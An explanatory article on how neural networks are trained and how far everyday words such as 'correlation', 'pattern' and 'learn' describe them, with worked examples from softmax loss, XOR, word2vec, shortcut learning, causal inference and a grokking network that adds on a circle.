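# Everyday words for neural network training, and how far comparisons with human learning hold

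## What happens to a network during training

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using a very large set of adjustable values called weights. Engineers write a procedure, called training, that sets these weights automatically. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous collections of text.

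People describe the result of training in words from human life. They say that a network learned French, picked up a pattern or memorised a poem, and that its makers taught it manners. Some of these descriptions are accurate. But an exact account of the training procedure, which takes a page or two, establishes much less about the inside of the finished network than the everyday words suggest.

### Weights, activations and tokens

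A network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies them by its weights, combines the products and passes a result to the next layer. These results, called activations, last only while the network processes one input and differ from input to input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. The word "neural" suggests more biology than there is. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the design descends from a 1940s model of the nerve cell, but that today's language networks no longer draw on it. The book illustrates the size of these networks with Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

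A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, often a whole word in English and more often a fragment in other languages. One German sentence of 12 words in the textbook comes to 27 tokens. The network takes a stretch of tokens, called the context, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the textbook's example, which uses a simplified vocabulary of four words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

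"Predicting the next token" means only that the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce a sentence, software around the network picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

### One training step, with numbers

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, needs no one to label the examples, because the right answer at each position in the text is the token that comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to that token, or −ln *p*. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

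In a toy model with one context, "The pet shop sold us a", the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The model's only weights are the scores for these two words, and both start at 0. Softmax gives each word a probability of 0.5. The training text continues with "cat", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

The gradient shows which way to move the scores. It is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. For a score that feeds into softmax, the slope is the probability the model gave minus the probability it should have given. The target for "cat" is 1 and for "dog" 0, so the slopes are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction opposite its slope, by the slope times the learning rate, a number the engineers choose. At a learning rate of 1, the scores go from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5),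 which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.731 and lowers the loss on "cat" to 0.313.

Suppose the same context appears again, followed by "dog". The model gave "dog" a probability of only 0.269, so the loss is 1.313, and the push back toward "dog" is stronger than the first push.

| Stage | Scores (cat, dog) | Probability of "cat" | Loss if "cat" comes next | Loss if "dog" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
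| Start | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| After a step on "cat" | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| After a further step on "dog" | (−0.231, 0.231) | 0.386 | 0.951 | 0.489 |

Engineers avoid jumps this large by using much smaller learning rates and by averaging the slopes over a batch of examples before adjusting the weights.

In a real network, a long chain of multiplications produces the scores, which are not themselves weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards along the chain to find the slope for every weight in it. A textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression*, works through the shortest possible chain. A small classifier judges whether a review is positive from the number of positive words and the number of negative words in it. All weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first training example is a favourable review with three positive words and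 two negative ones. After one step, the weight on positive words is 0.15 and the weight on negative words is 0.10, so for the moment the classifier wrongly counts negative words as evidence of a good review. The weight on negative words moved because the review contained some, and it moved in proportion to their number. Only training on further reviews, bad ones with many negative words, would push that weight below zero.

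A single training step does not distinguish the features of an example that matter from those that don't. Any such distinction emerges over many steps, as changes to the weights in opposite directions cancel and changes in the same direction add up.

### Where the training settles

In the pet shop example, suppose that "cat" follows this context 70% of the time in the training text and "dog" 30%. If the model gives "cat" the probability *p*, the average slope for the "cat" score is 0.7 × (*p* − 1) + 0.3 × *p*, which simplifies to *p* − 0.7. The slope is zero at *p* = 0.7, so training settles there if the steps are small enough.

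The average loss at that point is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611, which is the lowest that any value of *p* can give. A model that gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 would have a lower loss on the cats but a much higher loss on the dogs, for an average of 0.765. The remaining loss of 0.611 comes from variation in the text after this context, so a loss above zero doesn't by itself show that a network has failed to learn something.

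The same holds for any number of words and contexts. *LLM Biases* (2026) includes a proof that loss is lowest when the model gives each outcome in each context a probability equal to its frequency in that context in the data. The proof assumes that the prediction for each context can change without affecting the others. A real network uses the same weights for every context, so the proof doesn't show that a trained language model is simply a table of frequencies.

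In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how closely real networks match the table, using Pythia, a family of openly documented language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Izzo drew strings from the models' training text, counted what followed each string across the corpus, and measured how far the models' probabilities were from those counts. The match was almost perfect for about a fifth of the sample, and it generally improved with larger models and longer training. For many other strings, the probabilities and counts differed widely.

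The sample was also deliberately chosen to favour strings that recur. Most contexts do not recur, and a string of 20 tokens or more is unlikely to appear twice even in a huge corpus. For a context that occurs once, the table gives probability 1 to whatever came next, and for a context that never occurs it gives no probabilities. Nearly everything a user types into a chatbot, taken as a whole, is a context that never occurs in the training text. The frequencies in that text are therefore a good deal of help in working out where the loss pushes the network on old text, but they don't determine how it behaves on new text.

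### Fine-tuning: the same weights, different data

A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of such requests exist.

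Developers deal with this by fine-tuning, which means training the same weights further, either on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which uses a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this stage as the same as pretraining except for its smaller and better dataset. That is nearly right, since the loss has the same form, but in the usual set-up, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, only the response tokens count towards the loss.

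Later stages of training change the objective. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the other. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program can check the answer, and training makes rewarded responses more probable.

All of these stages change the weights learned in pretraining. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues against the common picture that fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core. The updates that make a model polite change the same weights that it uses to produce French.

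### What the procedure leaves open

To train a network, engineers have to specify an objective (the loss or the reward), the data, an architecture (how many units, in what arrangement) and an update rule such as gradient descent. A computer can then run the training, starting from random weights. The engineers don't specify how the network should reduce its loss. As OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

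One network might store a table of every sum in its training data, while another adds digit by digit and carries. If both give the right answers with equal confidence, they have the same loss on every training example, and the objective favours neither. Their answers differ only on sums that aren't in the data.

So even the people who trained a network have to investigate which computation it uses. OpenAI's researchers studied a very small case, how a model that writes Python code closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They trained models in which most weights are zero, stripped one down to the few connections the task needed, and found a mechanism that identifies the type of the opening mark and later retrieves and copies it. The training objective rewarded correct closing marks but did not specify this mechanism.

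Izzo's measurements include a subtler example. During Pythia's training, software cut the corpus into blocks of 2,049 tokens, and the network predicted each token from the preceding tokens in its block. A phrase therefore served as a complete context only when it opened a block. Strictly, the loss rewards matching only the next-token frequencies at those openings. Izzo counted frequencies at the openings, one token later, and 1,024 tokens later, and the models' predictions were about equally close to all three sets. The networks treat a phrase the same way wherever the blocks were cut. The objective did not require this, so presumably the architecture or the course of training caused it.

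Chance also affects the result of training. Izzo compared networks that had the same architecture and corpus but different starting weights and a different order of examples. The smallest networks' predictions differed from each other, on average, more than they differed from the frequency table. Larger networks' predictions were closer to each other than to the table. Something other than raw frequency therefore makes the larger networks' predictions similar, and the training procedure does not describe it.

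Everyday descriptions fill this gap. "Glorified autocomplete" implies that the network has learned very little, and "superhuman reasoner" implies that it has learned a great deal. Lin calls such slogans folk theories. Either could be roughly right about some network on some task, but neither follows from the fact that the network minimises a next-token loss.

### Weights, context and external stores

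A chatbot is a network plus a good deal of ordinary software, so it helps to check first whether the information in question is in the network. Lin distinguishes three places where such a system can hold information.

Training sets a network's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the network is currently processing, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. This text can change the output drastically. A few worked examples in a prompt can get a model to perform a task it otherwise handles badly, which researchers call in-context learning. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the activations change. The effect does not last beyond the conversation.

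External stores are databases, user profiles, saved conversations and search indexes that sit outside the network. Software looks up information in them and pastes it into the context. If a chatbot greets a returning user by name, software has most likely copied the name from a profile into the prompt. A saved conversation can also affect the weights, but only if the company later uses it as training data.

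The output alone often does not show which place was involved. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Other refusals come from the weights, and outside groups have reduced those by fine-tuning the model again. A user of the app sees a refusal either way. Anyone who claims that "the model" refuses, remembers or knows something needs to specify which of these places they mean, and claims about the weights are the hardest to check.

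### The words and what they claim

OpenAI's explanation for the public, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, last updated in April 2025, relies heavily on everyday words. It says that the model "learns patterns", that the company uses public information to "teach" it, and that the result resembles a teacher who can explain ideas "without memorizing or reproducing the original materials verbatim". The page also states that training adjusts the weights slightly and that the model keeps no copies of its training text. Adjusting the weights is a mechanical process, but a description of gradient descent is not enough to establish whether the adjusted weights still store some of the sentences.

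Accounts like this one often use the words "correlation", "pattern", "represent", "learn", "memorise" and "teach", and each implies something about what is inside the network after training. "Correlation" suggests a set of associations between words, while "pattern" could mean anything from a stock phrase to a working algorithm. Saying that a network represents something means that an internal state carries information about it and that the network uses that state. "Learn" usually implies an ability that extends to new cases, while "memorise" suggests that particular texts are stored in the weights. "Teach" also implies that what ended up in the weights is what somebody meant to teach.

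## Correlation: when the word is exact, when it is false and when it says nothing

People who say that a neural network only picks up correlations usually mean to play down what it has learned. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "correlation". In statistics, the word means a straight-line association between two quantities, but in conversation it can mean any statistical dependence.

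### Covariance, correlation and mutual information

The covariance of two quantities x and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or E[xy] − E[x]E[y], with E for the average. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations of x and y, which measure how widely each spreads, gives the correlation coefficient. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only if all the plotted pairs of x and y lie on a straight line.

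Two quantities can have zero correlation even when one completely determines the other. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and y is x². The average of xy is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, and the average of x is also 0, so the covariance and the correlation are both zero. As x rises, y falls and then rises by the same amount, so the best straight line through the points is flat.

Mutual information detects dependence of any shape. It compares the probability p(x, y) of each pair of values with p(x)p(y), the probability the pair would have if x and y were unrelated, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

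I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The result is zero only if x and y are independent. For x and x², it is 0.918 bits, which is all the uncertainty about y.

The loose claim, that networks extract statistical dependence, is true of any network whose predictions beat the best guess made without the input. It is true of a network that stores a table of sums, a network that adds digit by digit, and a pocket calculator. Saying in this sense that a chatbot merely finds correlations therefore rules out almost nothing about how it works. The narrow claim, that networks extract straight-line associations between pairs of quantities, rules out a great deal and is correct for some networks.

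### Where the narrow claim holds

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but only multiplies and adds, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks have between layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how such a network learns. Their network receives an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties as ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are two tables of weights. If gradient descent takes small steps to reduce the squared error, the weights change on average as follows:

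τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ

Here Σʸˣ is the input-output correlation matrix, a table of the average product of each property with each input. Σˣ is the same kind of table for pairs of inputs, and τ sets the time scale. The entries in both tables are plain averages of products, which equal covariances when the quantities average zero. The equations contain nothing else about the data, so two datasets with the same two tables would train the network identically.

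The equations also give the order of learning. The singular value decomposition splits Σʸˣ into components, each of which links a contrast among items to a contrast among properties and has a strength *s*. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the starting weights are small, as Saxe and colleagues assumed, each component grows in the network along an S-shaped curve, from a small starting value ε to almost its full strength. This takes a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε), so the network learns strong components first.

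Their illustration uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version below, all four can grow, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. The strengths are correct up to a common factor, and the times assume a starting value of 0.01.

| Component | Strength | Learning time, relative to the slowest |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 0.46 |
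| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network separates animals from plants before it separates the two animals, because more properties differ between animals and plants than between the two animals. If a network with a single layer of weights learned from the same table, all its components would approach full strength at the same rate. So even in this simple case, the order of learning depends on the architecture as well as the correlations.

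Word2vec, a widely used program of the 2010s that turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), comes nearly as close to the narrow claim. It trains on pairs of words that occur near each other in text, plus *k* invented pairs for every real one. It adjusts the vectors so that their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) indicates whether a pair is real. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived what those dot products converge to.

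Take a corpus of a million pairs, in which "Canada" appears 1,000 times, "snow" 2,000 times, and the two together 20 times. Chance alone would put them together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If *k* is 5, training presents the pair as real 20 times and as invented about 10 times. As with the cats and dogs of the pet shop, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency, here 20/30. Word2vec computes that probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the dot product, so z settles at ln(20/10), or 0.693. In general,

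z = ln [p(w, c) / (p(w)p(c))] − ln *k*

where w is a word and c a neighbouring word. The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the pair. Its average over all pairs is the mutual information defined above, apart from the base of the logarithm. Word2vec therefore compresses a table of co-occurrence counts. "Pairwise" is exactly right for it, while "linear" is only roughly right, since the table holds logarithms of ratios.

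The derivation assumes vectors long enough for every dot product to take its own best value. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, its objective fell 6% to 7.4% short of the best possible value, depending on *k*. With 100 numbers, it fell 8% to 39% short. How a program compresses the table also affects what the vectors are good for. Vectors that Levy and Goldberg made directly from the table by singular value decomposition did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity, but worse on analogies.

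Those analogies are the best-known product of word2vec. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to that for "queen". Counts of how often pairs of words occur together are enough to produce this result, even though it looks like a grasp of royalty and sex. Such counts can therefore contain more than the phrase "mere correlation" suggests. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect from a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes that determine how often it occurs with other words. Roughly, if being royal multiplies a word's chance of appearing near "throne" by the same factor for men and women, then the logarithm of that chance changes by the same amount for both, and the subtraction works.

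### A rule with no correlations

Many rules cannot be detected from pairwise correlations. The simplest is XOR ("exclusive or"). Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let y be their product.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | x₁y | x₂y | x₁x₂y | relu(x₁+x₂) | relu(−x₁−x₂) | Sum of the two, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
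| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | **0** | **1** | | | |

The averages of x₁, x₂ and y are all 0, so the covariance of each input with y is the average of their product, which is also 0. Each input also has zero mutual information with y, so neither input alone helps predict y, even with a nonlinear rule. Together the two inputs determine y completely, and their joint mutual information with it is 1 bit. The lowest-order moment that shows this dependence is the third-order one, the average of x₁x₂y, which is 1.

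A deep linear network can't learn this rule. The rule's input-output correlation matrix contains only zeros, so the network's best prediction is always 0. An ordinary network can compute the rule with only two hidden units that use relu, a standard nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last column shows that relu(x₁+x₂) + relu(−x₁−x₂) − 1 equals y in every case.

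English has rules like this. Whether a reviewer liked a film depends on both the adjective, "good" or "bad", and whether "not" comes before it. If "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" were equally common, neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" would by itself predict the verdict.

In fairness to the narrow claim, the hidden unit relu(x₁+x₂) does correlate with y, with a coefficient of 0.58, and so does the other hidden unit. The network's final step is a weighted sum that uses those correlations. But the network computes these quantities itself, and they are not in the data. Anyone who says that a network has found correlations should therefore be able to say what correlates with what. If they mean that the last layer's activations correlate with the target, the claim is true of nearly every network and doesn't explain what the earlier layers do.

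### Simple statistics first

The XOR formula proves that a suitable network exists, but not that gradient descent finds such solutions in practice. Experiments on image and language networks show that training goes beyond pairwise statistics, though it usually starts with them.

Statisticians sort the regularities in a dataset by order. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) describes them with quantities called cumulants. The first is the mean, the second describes correlations between pairs of variables, and the higher ones describe correlations among three or more. The bell-shaped Gaussian distribution has only the first two. Images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to a set of real images therefore keep the means and covariances of the original pixels but none of their other regularities.

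Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, used this trick on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch version.) They made three imitations, or clones, of the training set, one consisting of Gaussian samples and two produced by image generators of increasing quality. They then trained copies of ResNet18, an image classifier, from the same starting weights on the real photographs and on each clone, and tested all of them on real photographs. The network trained on the Gaussian clone did as well as the one trained on photographs for about the first 50 training steps. The networks trained on the two better clones did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

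At the start of training, then, the network gained nothing useful from the photographs beyond their means and covariances. By the end the higher-order cumulants mattered a great deal, and Bardone and Goldt report from the same experiments that removing them from the training data lowers test accuracy by up to 65%. The sequence also appeared in a network already trained on another image collection, so it isn't a by-product of random starting weights.

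Equal accuracy is still indirect evidence, because two networks can score the same for different reasons. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they edited pictures from one class until their means and covariances matched those of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relied on other features would keep assigning the old class, and would choose the new one less often than the 10% expected by chance. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, the ConvNeXt network assigned the new class to over 40% of the edited pictures. That share fell later in training. In another test, the researchers removed all the higher-order information, and some networks early in training were more accurate on the resulting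 coloured static than on real photographs.

For text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies are equivalent to the moments of the token sequence when each token is coded as a list of zeros with a single 1. They then generated text from the single-token and pair frequencies of the training corpus and measured the Pythia models' loss on it throughout training. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single-token text than for pair text, then rose until about step 1,024 as the models learned regularities that the artificial text lacks. Later, the larger models' loss fell again, apparently because they could infer from the context what kind of text they were processing.

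Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, followed the same process for interactions among larger numbers of tokens. They trained a model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text and tested it on clones of that text that preserved interactions among only a limited number of tokens. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, the losses on all the clones stayed close together. The loss stopped improving after about 60 passes on the clones limited to interactions among a few tokens, but kept falling on those that included interactions among more tokens.

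*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) extends the finding to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For about the first 1,000 training steps, a model trained on greyscale CIFAR10 photographs removed noise from real photographs no better than from Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances. After that it did better on the photographs.

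The same authors use a simple model to give a mathematical reason for the order. If each input contains *d* numbers, learning a pairwise regularity takes a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*, and learning a fourth-order regularity on its own takes at least about *d*³. A 32-by-32 greyscale image has 1,024 pixels, so, ignoring constants, the pairwise regularity would take about a thousand examples and the fourth-order one at least about a billion. Real networks evidently don't need a billion. Bardone and Goldt had proposed that, for classifiers, this is because the hidden causes behind the pairwise and higher-order regularities tend to vary together, so learning the pairwise ones helps the network learn the higher-order ones. In their simulations, linking the hidden causes made higher-order learning start after about ten thousand steps instead of about a million.

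The sequence is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, suggest that networks may learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that in natural data those happen to be the low-order ones. Testing whether frequency or simplicity determines the order would require training data in which common patterns are complicated and rare ones are simple. Few such experiments have been run at realistic scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about the effects of data statistics, but that researchers typically avoid them because of the cost.

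### Correlation functions as an explanation

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward say they think the word "correlation" deserves a better reputation. They start from the old puzzle of why deep networks usually do well on new images, even though the networks often have more weights than training examples and could fit accidental details that don't recur. Classical learning theory gives no useful guarantee here because it allows for data of any kind. Batterman and Woodward answer that images of the real world are far from arbitrary. Neighbouring pixels have similar brightness except at the edges of objects, and similar statistics recur at every scale. On this account, networks succeed because they find correlations among many pixels that characterise cats or trucks.

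Their tool comes from the physics of materials. An N-point correlation function gives the probability that N points at chosen distances from one another all have some property. How well heat flows through a mixture of a conductor and an insulator depends on their proportions and on whether the insulating regions join up. Correlations among three or more points carry information about these connections that pair correlations lack.

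They report a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every pixel turned black or white. For each digit, they mapped how often two pixels at a given distance were both white, and how often a third pixel at a fixed offset was white as well. Digits such as sevens and fours were clearly easier to tell apart with the three-point maps than with the two-point maps.

This shows that the images contain the information, but not that a network uses it. For that step, Batterman and Woodward rely mainly on the clone experiments, which they call somewhat preliminary. Stretching the term also makes it less informative. For a set of black-and-white images, the correlation functions of all orders together determine the whole distribution, so "the network finds N-point correlations" is a substantial claim if N is 3, but as N grows it approaches the loose claim that the network finds some dependence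 or other.

A correlation function also does not describe a computation. In the XOR example, the third-order moment, which is 1, identifies the regularity a network has to exploit, but it would be the same whether the network used two relu units or a stored list of the four cases. Batterman and Woodward, who set out to explain why networks generalise, accept that the correlations involved may be too complicated to translate into any category a person would recognise.

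### Correlation and causation

Critics who say "mere correlation" are often contrasting it with causation, in which case the order of the statistics doesn't matter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. He objects that a system which learns only which things occur together can't work out what would happen if somebody intervened.

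Suppose a barometer's needle drops on 20% of days, and a storm follows 80% of those drops and 20% of the other days. Storms then come on 32% of days. A network trained on these records reaches its lowest loss by giving a storm a probability of 0.8 whenever the needle drops. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand on a day chosen at random, the probability of a storm that day is 0.32. But the records would look the same if low needles caused storms, and then pushing the needle down would make the probability 0.8. Neither a larger network nor more records of the same kind could distinguish these two cases, so Pearl's premise is sound on this point.

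Shortcut learning is a practical version of the problem. Biderman and colleagues describe it as reliance on features that predict the right answer in a benchmark but don't cause it to be right. They cite work from 2019 on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored well on standard tests by using superficial cues in sentence structure, but failed on sentences designed so that those cues would mislead them. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both sentences use the same words.

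In a gentler version of their picture edit, Belrose and colleagues changed only individual pixel values to match those of another class. A Pekinese dog recoloured to match goldfish is still plainly a dog. Yet from about step 16 to step 4,096 of training on CIFAR10, all the networks they tested tended to assign such pictures to the class that had supplied the colours, and the effect peaked at step 512. This shortcut was temporary because real photographs contain plenty of evidence against it.

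Some training sets contain no such evidence. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine a collection of photographs in which every picture of a fire truck, and no other picture, has a small blue line in the corner. The rule "blue line" gives the right label every time, so it has the same loss as the rule "fire truck". They call such a rule a false structure, and conjecture that current training forces classifiers to learn false structures. In support, they cite experiments in which one almost invisible change, applied to a whole set of test images, altered more than 90% of the labels the classifiers gave. That is strong evidence that the classifiers depended on something people don't use, but not that they used nothing else. "Forces" therefore seems too strong.

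*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) suggests when a network will replace a shortcut with a correct rule. It compares the network to a program that has to describe its training labels as briefly as possible, by stating a rule and then specifying what the rule leaves uncertain. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per example, while a correct rule takes 5,000 bits and leaves none. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to about 10,400 examples, and the correct rule does beyond that. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the path the theory predicts. By the same arithmetic, a shortcut that is right 100% of the time still gives the shorter description however many examples of the same kind are added. The network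 would need examples where the shortcut fails, such as a blue line without a fire truck.

"Spurious" describes how a correlation behaves outside the training set. Within the set, a spurious correlation and a causal one can be equally strong.

The main reply to Pearl's objection applies specifically to language models, because people write about what they did and what happened next, as well as what they observed. Such accounts appear in laboratory reports, recipes and complaints about broken software. Suppose the training text includes accounts of people who moved a barometer's needle by hand, up or down. To reach the lowest loss, a model must then give a storm a probability of 0.8 after "the needle fell" and 0.32 after "I pushed the needle down". Ordinary next-token training thus favours a model that distinguishes observing from intervening wherever the text does. A learner of pairwise correlations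 would miss this distinction, because it depends on three variables together: the needle's position, whether someone moved it by hand, and whether a storm follows.

Text does record interventions, but that fact supports less than it may seem to. Writers report successes more readily than failures, and they state false causes as confidently as real ones. A model can also repeat that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out a cause that nobody has written down.

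*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) addresses that harder ability in systems that learn only from recorded data and can act for the first time when tested. It reports that such systems can learn strategies for finding and using causes, particularly if the data include explanations. The data can contain a strategy for experimenting, and a system that has learned it can apply it to causes that never appeared in the data. The test environments relied on simplifying assumptions, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold in practice without them. According to the paper, active learning will probably be more effective in many cases, and confounding (a hidden common cause, like the air pressure behind both needle and storm) will probably remain a difficulty for passive learners.

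Pearl's objection also assumes that training is passive, which is true of only part of the training of current chatbots. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a test, the model's output is an intervention, and the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* predicts that models fine-tuned this way will generally develop more robust causal strategies than models trained only on recorded data.

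## Pattern: from surface regularities to algorithms

People use the word "pattern" both to praise neural networks ("it finds patterns no human could see") and to dismiss them ("it only matches patterns"), and they can be describing the same network.

### What counts as a pattern

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) proposed that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but the message "ten rows of ninety, ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter and transmits the same grid.

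A pattern can have exceptions. If a printing fault flips nine of the dots, the message must also include their positions, at about 10 bits each, but the total is still far below 900 bits. If the fault flips each dot with a probability of one half, the bars disappear completely.

A repeated phrase is a pattern by this test, since a program can store "yours sincerely" once and point to it afterwards. The agreement of verbs with their subjects is also a pattern, because "the dogs" already determines whether "is" or "are" comes next. Addition is a pattern too, because listing the 10,000 sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 76,000 bits, while a program that adds digit by digit and carries takes a few lines.

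"Pattern matching" is a narrower term. *What Is a Pattern?* (1975), a memo filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, explains how programmers use it. A pattern is a template with variables, and an object matches if some choice of values turns the template into that object. For example, "Lima is the capital of Peru" matches "X is the capital of Y". In arguments about AI, the phrase usually means comparing an input with stored pieces of text, which is a cruder process. A system that could do only this would fail on any sum it hadn't stored, while one that had found the pattern behind addition could solve new sums.

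### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that went from one of these conditions to the other. Its task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible addition problems. They trained the network on 30% of the problems, for 40,000 passes through the data, and tested it on the rest.

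The network soon got every training sum right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

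sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The cosine of their sum is (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score, the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum:

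cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here w is the angle per step, 30 degrees on the 12-hour dial. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as high, at 0.87. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies, as if the clock had several hands turning at different speeds, and adds the scores. On the 12-hour dial, two hands are enough to separate the right answer from the rest.

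| Candidate for 8 + 7 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network used five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it −1.97.

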